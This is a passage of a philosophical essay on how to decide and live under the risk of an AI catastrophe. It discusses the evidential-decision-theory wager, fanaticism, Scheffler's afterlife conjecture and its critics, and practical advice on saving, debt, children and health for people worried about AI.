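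By the evidential calculation, taking only B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By the causal calculation, taking both saves one more life than taking only B. Someone with 1% credence in evidential decision theory and 99% in causal decision theory should therefore take both if she weighs each theory's stakes by her credence in it, because 1% of 8.8 is less than 99% of 1.

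But the universe may contain many similar people facing similar choices. Taking only B would then be evidence that they do the same, which raises the evidential stakes and leaves the causal ones unchanged. If her choice is evidence that each of them is just 1% more likely to take only B, 1,025 such people are enough to favor taking only B. MacAskill and colleagues think there will probably be far more, since Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. They conclude that an altruistic person should generally follow evidential decision theory even if she thinks it is probably wrong.

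The argument depends on *hedging*, which means giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably false if more is at stake according to it. To support hedging, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that box A is empty. Taking both boxes is then just as good as taking only B according to causal decision theory, but much worse according to evidential decision theory, so it seems sensible to take only B even with a low credence in the evidential theory. They also imagine a $5 book from the future that proves which theory is correct. Not buying it would seem reckless when lives depend on the choice, although according to each theory by itself, it is better to save the money.

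These cases are persuasive, but MacAskill and colleagues say it is an open question whether people ought to hedge. Someone unsure which decision theory is right should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then how to handle this second uncertainty, and so on without end. One possible answer is to follow the theory one finds most plausible, but if that is correct, the Wager fails. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that if people ought to hedge, they should usually act as the evidential theory recommends.

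Her choice is good news about what similar people do only if they also share her values. MacAskill and colleagues describe an evil twin who always chooses as you do, but gives his winnings, which are half the size of yours, to a charity that undoes the work of yours. Including this twin cuts the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, below the causal stakes of $10,000. They reply that among a vast number of similar people, it would be a striking coincidence if good and evil twins cancelled out. That reply is incomplete, because if she has no idea which kind is more common, her choice gives her no good news on balance, even if she is sure that the numbers are unequal. She needs some reason to think that people who reason like her tend to share her values. This is plausible, but nobody has observed the distant ones to check.

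### Favouring a theory because one matters more under it

A person who follows the Wager keeps her credence in evidential decision theory at 1% and multiplies the stakes by that figure. This avoids the mistake of the inflated gain, in which the researcher assumed that her world was contingent and ignored how unlikely that was. She should likewise multiply her gain by the probability of contingent worlds.

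It does share the weakness of bets on tiny probabilities. It can lead her to follow a theory she considers almost certainly false, because her choice would matter so much if the theory were true. If only one in a million of the 10¹⁶ future people faces a similar choice, with the same 1% correlation, a credence of about 1 in 900 million in the evidential theory is enough for her to follow it. MacAskill and colleagues find that if the universe is infinite, any credence above zero is enough on one leading way of comparing infinite totals.

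Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) argues that it also affects the best-known method for handling uncertainty between moral theories, which weights each theory's verdict by one's credence in it. But fanaticism may not be a decisive objection, because the alternatives also have problems. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must, among other things, let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

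The Wager also differs from ordinary planning for contingent worlds. The researcher can look for evidence about whether her world is contingent, for example by seeing how legislators respond to a campaign, and can lower her estimate if they ignore it. She can't test evidential decision theory this way, because even a complete record of everything that happened wouldn't settle whether she should have counted other people's choices. Since no evidence could reduce the multiplier, it is a poor basis for giving up a career.

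Hedging is more useful when the correlated people are few and known than when they are distant civilisations. With the figures above, pausing is worth 2 on the evidential theory and −0.4 on the causal one, so a laboratory that is unsure which theory is right should pause if its credence in the evidential one is more than one in six. The laboratory can also investigate whether its rivals really do reason as it does. If it found that they were only 20% likely to pause even given its own pause, pausing would be worth 0.2 on the evidential theory, and the laboratory would need a credence of more than two in three.

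## Whether actions can matter without changing the outcome

Suppose the researcher learns for certain that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can prevent or delay it. Her project can no longer help, and neither can the thousand people who reason as she does. Suppose the things a takeover might ordinarily leave open, such as who survives, are settled too. She still has to decide how to spend the time left.

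### Thirty days after your death

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that you would be deeply dismayed even though you wouldn't experience the collision, and concludes that people care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that you would first weigh the happiness the asteroid would end against the suffering it would end.

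Scheffler then asks what you would do with your remaining years. The projects most likely to lose their point are those that will succeed only in the distant future, if at all, and those whose value comes from helping many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions. Much political activism, work on safer buildings and environmental protection would lose some of their point for similar reasons. Writers and scholars might lose heart because they imagine future readers, and so might people who maintain a tradition because they want to hand it on. Fewer people would want children. Scheffler thinks the pursuit of comfort and pleasure would probably change least.

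You might be dismayed only because the asteroid would kill people you love. To remove that explanation, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, and then humanity ends. He finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair, and that even food, music and sex might lose some of their appeal. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people there would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. (By "afterlife" he means other people living on after you.)

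Some things would still matter. People in severe pain would want relief as much as ever. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance and might become a greater comfort, although friends usually need other interests to share. Playing Monopoly would be no more pointless than before, but Scheffler wonders whether people would still enjoy a break from serious matters when so few serious matters were left.

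The conjecture is about what people would feel, and they could be mistaken about what their projects were worth. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe humanity will continue. Few of us would expect the drug to make cancer research worthwhile again, so we evidently think the value of the research depends on whether humanity will actually continue. He thinks we are right about cancer research but is less sure about scholarship, such as a study of Bulgarian military history. Alignment research is like cancer research in this respect. If it can't prevent the catastrophe, the researcher has little reason to continue unless she enjoys the work.

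### Wolf, Frankfurt and later critics

The lectures appeared in 2013 as a book with replies by other philosophers. Susan Wolf accepts that the news would be disorienting at first but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife*, she thinks they could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". She and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end came soon after his own death. Wolf thinks he would still have plenty of time and reason to do something useful.

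Harry Frankfurt replied that people value many things for their own sake, and that painting a marvellous picture could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be left to admire it. He also suggested that our wish for humanity to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection. That would explain where the wish came from without showing that it is mistaken, just as an evolutionary account of parental love doesn't show that the love isn't real.

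In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler answers Frankfurt's point about painting by arguing that someone can believe philosophy is valuable in itself and still have no motivation to write more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that the sea will submerge shortly after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write his reply to Scheffler there. But Altshuler acknowledges that the island has no living readers either. A painter in Scheffler's case could show her work to other people for the rest of her life.

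In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people ought to react to the prospect of human extinction. He imagines Alice carving an ice sculpture that will be exhibited for one evening, with no photographs allowed, and then melt. While carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much as before, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake to consider it less worthwhile. He adds that most people's work and hobbies mainly benefit people already alive, and that those who lose a project could often find another just as meaningful. They could still reasonably regret the loss, as a family that has spent years preparing to visit the Louvre can regret that it burned down even if they have a better holiday elsewhere.

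Wolf and Timmerman seem right about a nurse, whose patients need her as much as before. Their replies are less comforting for a scientist who has spent thirty years on one disease and can't easily start again.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Scheffler "had better be wrong", because there will be a last generation. If its members' lives have no meaning, the generation before them loses part of what gave meaning to theirs, and so on back to us. But the loss reaches us in full only if each generation depends entirely on the next. Suppose 40% of the meaning of a life comes from things that need no future, and the other 60% is proportional to how meaningful the next generation's lives are. The last generation then has 40% of the full amount, the one before it 64%, the one before that 78%, and the tenth from the end more than 99%. If Wolf and Frankfurt are right that a good deal of meaning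 would survive without a future, that is enough to keep the loss from passing all the way back to us.

### When the end comes within your own lifetime

*Living On Through Others*, from the radio programme Philosophy Talk, asks listeners to imagine that the world will end in thirty days. This scenario is closer than Scheffler's to what pessimists about AI fear, because they expect to die in the catastrophe themselves. Scheffler left your own life span unchanged so that any loss of meaning had to come from what would happen to other people. In the AI case, it could also come from dying young. Altshuler points out that people choose projects with some idea of how much time they have, so learning that they will die soon is often enough to undermine those projects. A patient with two years to live may well abandon a ten-year project even though humanity will go on. Despair about AI is therefore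 weak evidence for Scheffler's conjecture.

Wolf's reply also loses some force as the time gets shorter. Alvy could learn a lot in ten years, but he would have little reason to do his homework if the world were ending next week. With less time left, a difference of two years can decide whether a slow project is worth starting. Suppose one team can develop a treatment that will help 10,000 patients a year, starting in eight years, while a clinic could use the same money to help 1,000 patients a year starting now. If the world ends in thirty years, the treatment helps 220,000 people and the clinic 30,000. If it ends in ten years, the treatment still helps 20,000 and the clinic 10,000. The clinic is the better choice only if the end is less than about nine years away, and the treatment helps nobody if the world ends in eight years.

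It also matters that everyone dies together. Prindle Institute's *Reflections on Communal Annihilation* imagines "periodical people", who live in groups whose members all die at the same moment. They needn't worry about leaving dependents or grieving friends behind, but they also lose some of the powerful consolations we have. A parent who expects AI to kill everyone doesn't need life insurance, but can't take comfort in thinking that her children will grow old.

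### Reasons that don't require preventing the catastrophe

An engineer who thinks her company is building something that will kill people may want to leave to stop taking part. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will reply that leaving benefits only her, because someone else will take her job and the same people will die just as soon. Her replacement may even be less careful. This reply is good when a person's involvement is slight, such as paying for a chatbot, but less convincing when their part is central. Most people think a soldier should refuse to shoot prisoners even if the next man in line will do it, and even if he is severely punished for refusing. Avoiding complicity can therefore justify giving up a career. But it gives the engineer no reason to work on AI safety afterwards, since she would be just as uninvolved if she became a gardener.

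Objections to taking part in AI development are often about results. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*) tells readers not to invest in AI companies that might be short of money, because their investment would speed up AI. He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects their funding. Someone who objected to profiting from a dangerous technology, whatever the effect, would refuse those shares too.

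One reason not to calm a frightened man with a lie, even in the last month of the world, is that he still has choices to make. If he knew there would be no next summer, he might visit a brother he hasn't spoken to for years. A consequentialist can accept that reason, but could also argue that lies do much of their harm by slowly destroying trust, which hardly matters so close to the end. Someone who values honesty for its own sake would refuse to lie even if the man had nothing left to decide. Refusing to deceive people can justify losing a job that consists of misleading the public about a danger, but volunteering bad news is rarely worth more than an awkward conversation. thezvi wouldn't lie to a dying grandmother who asked him whether there is a heaven, but he wouldn't bring up the subject either, and he sees no point in stressing to young children that they may not grow up.

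Solidarity is a reason to share a burden with people one belongs with. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that we have reason to care about humanity's future because we are attached to humanity, rather than because we contribute to its future. Such attachment can outlast any hope of helping, so it might lead someone to join a vigil when it is too late for a protest. A consequentialist would value her presence only for the comfort it gives, and would prefer that she visit a lonely neighbour if that gave more. But strikers who have all given up their wages may feel betrayed by a colleague who keeps working, even if one more striker would make no difference. Solidarity can justify a fairly large sacrifice from someone when other people are making the same one and counting on her to join them. If everyone knows the strike can't succeed, though, they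 would do better to release one another from that commitment and go back to work. Without a shared commitment, solidarity seldom justifies a sacrifice larger than an evening at a vigil.

Promises matter to a consequentialist mainly because people rely on them. If the researcher has promised a funder a report due after the world ends, nobody will rely on it and she can stop writing. On the opposing view, the funder has a claim on her until he gives it up, though we would expect him to. The disagreement is clearer when nobody can release her. Suppose she promised a friend, now dead, to look after his garden, which nobody visits. A consequentialist sees no reason to continue unless she enjoys it, but many people would think she still owes him an hour a week. The promise alone hardly justifies more time than that. Someone who promised to nurse a sick husband may owe him years of her time, but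 much of that obligation comes from his need for her.

The value of caring for people who are alive now depends on its results, but not on whether it prevents the catastrophe. Vitamin A supplements, for example, could still give a child several more years of life before it happens. A consequentialist objects only when someone helps their own family although strangers need the money more. Care for living people can therefore justify a very large sacrifice, and it is the only one of these reasons that consequentialists and their critics both fully accept.

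These reasons can also affect a choice when the outcome is uncertain. The researcher's project imposed a burden of 100 units in every world, and at a 5% probability of contingent worlds its expected gain was only 50. If joining also lets her keep a promise to her colleagues, which she values at 60 units in every world, the expected gain exceeds the burden by 10 units. She can count those 60 units only if staying out would break the promise. If she would also value working with people she admires, she should first ask whether she could do that in an easier job.

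### Dignity and courage

Yudkowsky measures "dignity" by the odds of survival, so once the outcome is fixed, nobody can gain any and it gives no reason to act. A nurse who looked after her patients until the last day would earn none by his measure, although most people would call her death dignified. The ordinary meaning can mislead people into continuing with a hopeless plan because it feels noble.

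Callard takes courage to mean something closer to its ordinary meaning, that things can still matter a great deal to you when you know you are going to die. Her example is the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 who attacked their hijackers on 11 September 2001, so that the plane crashed in a field instead of into the Capitol. Callard acknowledges that they could tell themselves they were saving other people. The last generation will have no later people to save, and she doesn't know what its members could care about as passionately. Caring about one another would be a partial answer, since pain is just as bad in the last month of the world as in any other.

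### How to live without knowing

In reality, the researcher doesn't know whether the catastrophe will happen. thezvi thinks it is very likely if someone builds AGI reasonably soon, but he still tells worried readers that a normal life is worth living. Barak expects things to turn out well, and he gave worried young readers similar advice. Their agreement suggests that much of this advice doesn't depend on how pessimistic a person is.

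thezvi's main warning is against burning bridges. A normal future might still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will be under stress long before it arrives. They may also find it hard to admit they were wrong, because the consequences would be so painful. He recalls an earlier episode in which people he knew acted on alarming beliefs that, he thinks, had spread through their social circle without much evidence. Proving one's sincerity to sceptics is, in his view, a very bad reason to do anything drastic.

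thezvi advises people to keep saving. RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. thezvi thinks that may not have been so crazy, but he points out that Americans can empty such an account early by paying tax and a 10% penalty. The money would be available in a crisis, perhaps when a donor could do the most good. This is a good argument for savings that people can withdraw early, but a weaker one for a pension that pays nothing until they are 65.

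thezvi advises against large debts, apart from a mortgage. Suppose the researcher borrows $50,000 to enjoy now, and repaying it in 2033 would hurt her three times as much as spending it helps. The loan is worthwhile only if her chance of having to repay is below one in three. Her 67.5% probability of catastrophe is just high enough if all of it falls before the loan is due, but if half of it falls later, she has a 66% chance of having to repay. Someone with a much higher probability of an early catastrophe would get a different answer, though thezvi thinks such confidence is unwarranted.

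*Dying with whimsy* recommends making the next few years the best ones. thezvi agrees that it makes sense to take a few long-awaited trips sooner, but he thinks living only for pleasure feels empty within a year, though he concedes that people differ. Someone who expects to live only two more years has less reason to worry about the pleasure wearing off than someone who expects ten.

Thezvi's advice to have children depends more on personal values than his other advice does. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and he believes that children make the world better even if it then ends. Scheffler thought far fewer people would want children who were certain to die soon after their parents, even though those children might live for fifty years. A couple who think a short, happy life is a good thing to give a child can agree with thezvi even if they are very pessimistic, but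 a couple who think it wrong to create someone who will probably die young would need a much more hopeful forecast to agree.

Staying healthy, keeping close to friends and being able to change course are good advice under almost any forecast. They also take less time away from useful work than they seem to. A person who works 70 hours a week for two years and is then too exhausted to work for a third averages 47 hours a week, less than a colleague who works 50 throughout. The exhausting pace is better only if the work has to be done in those first two years, when it provides 40% more hours. A researcher who believes she is in that position should agree with her family on a date to stop before she is too tired to judge.
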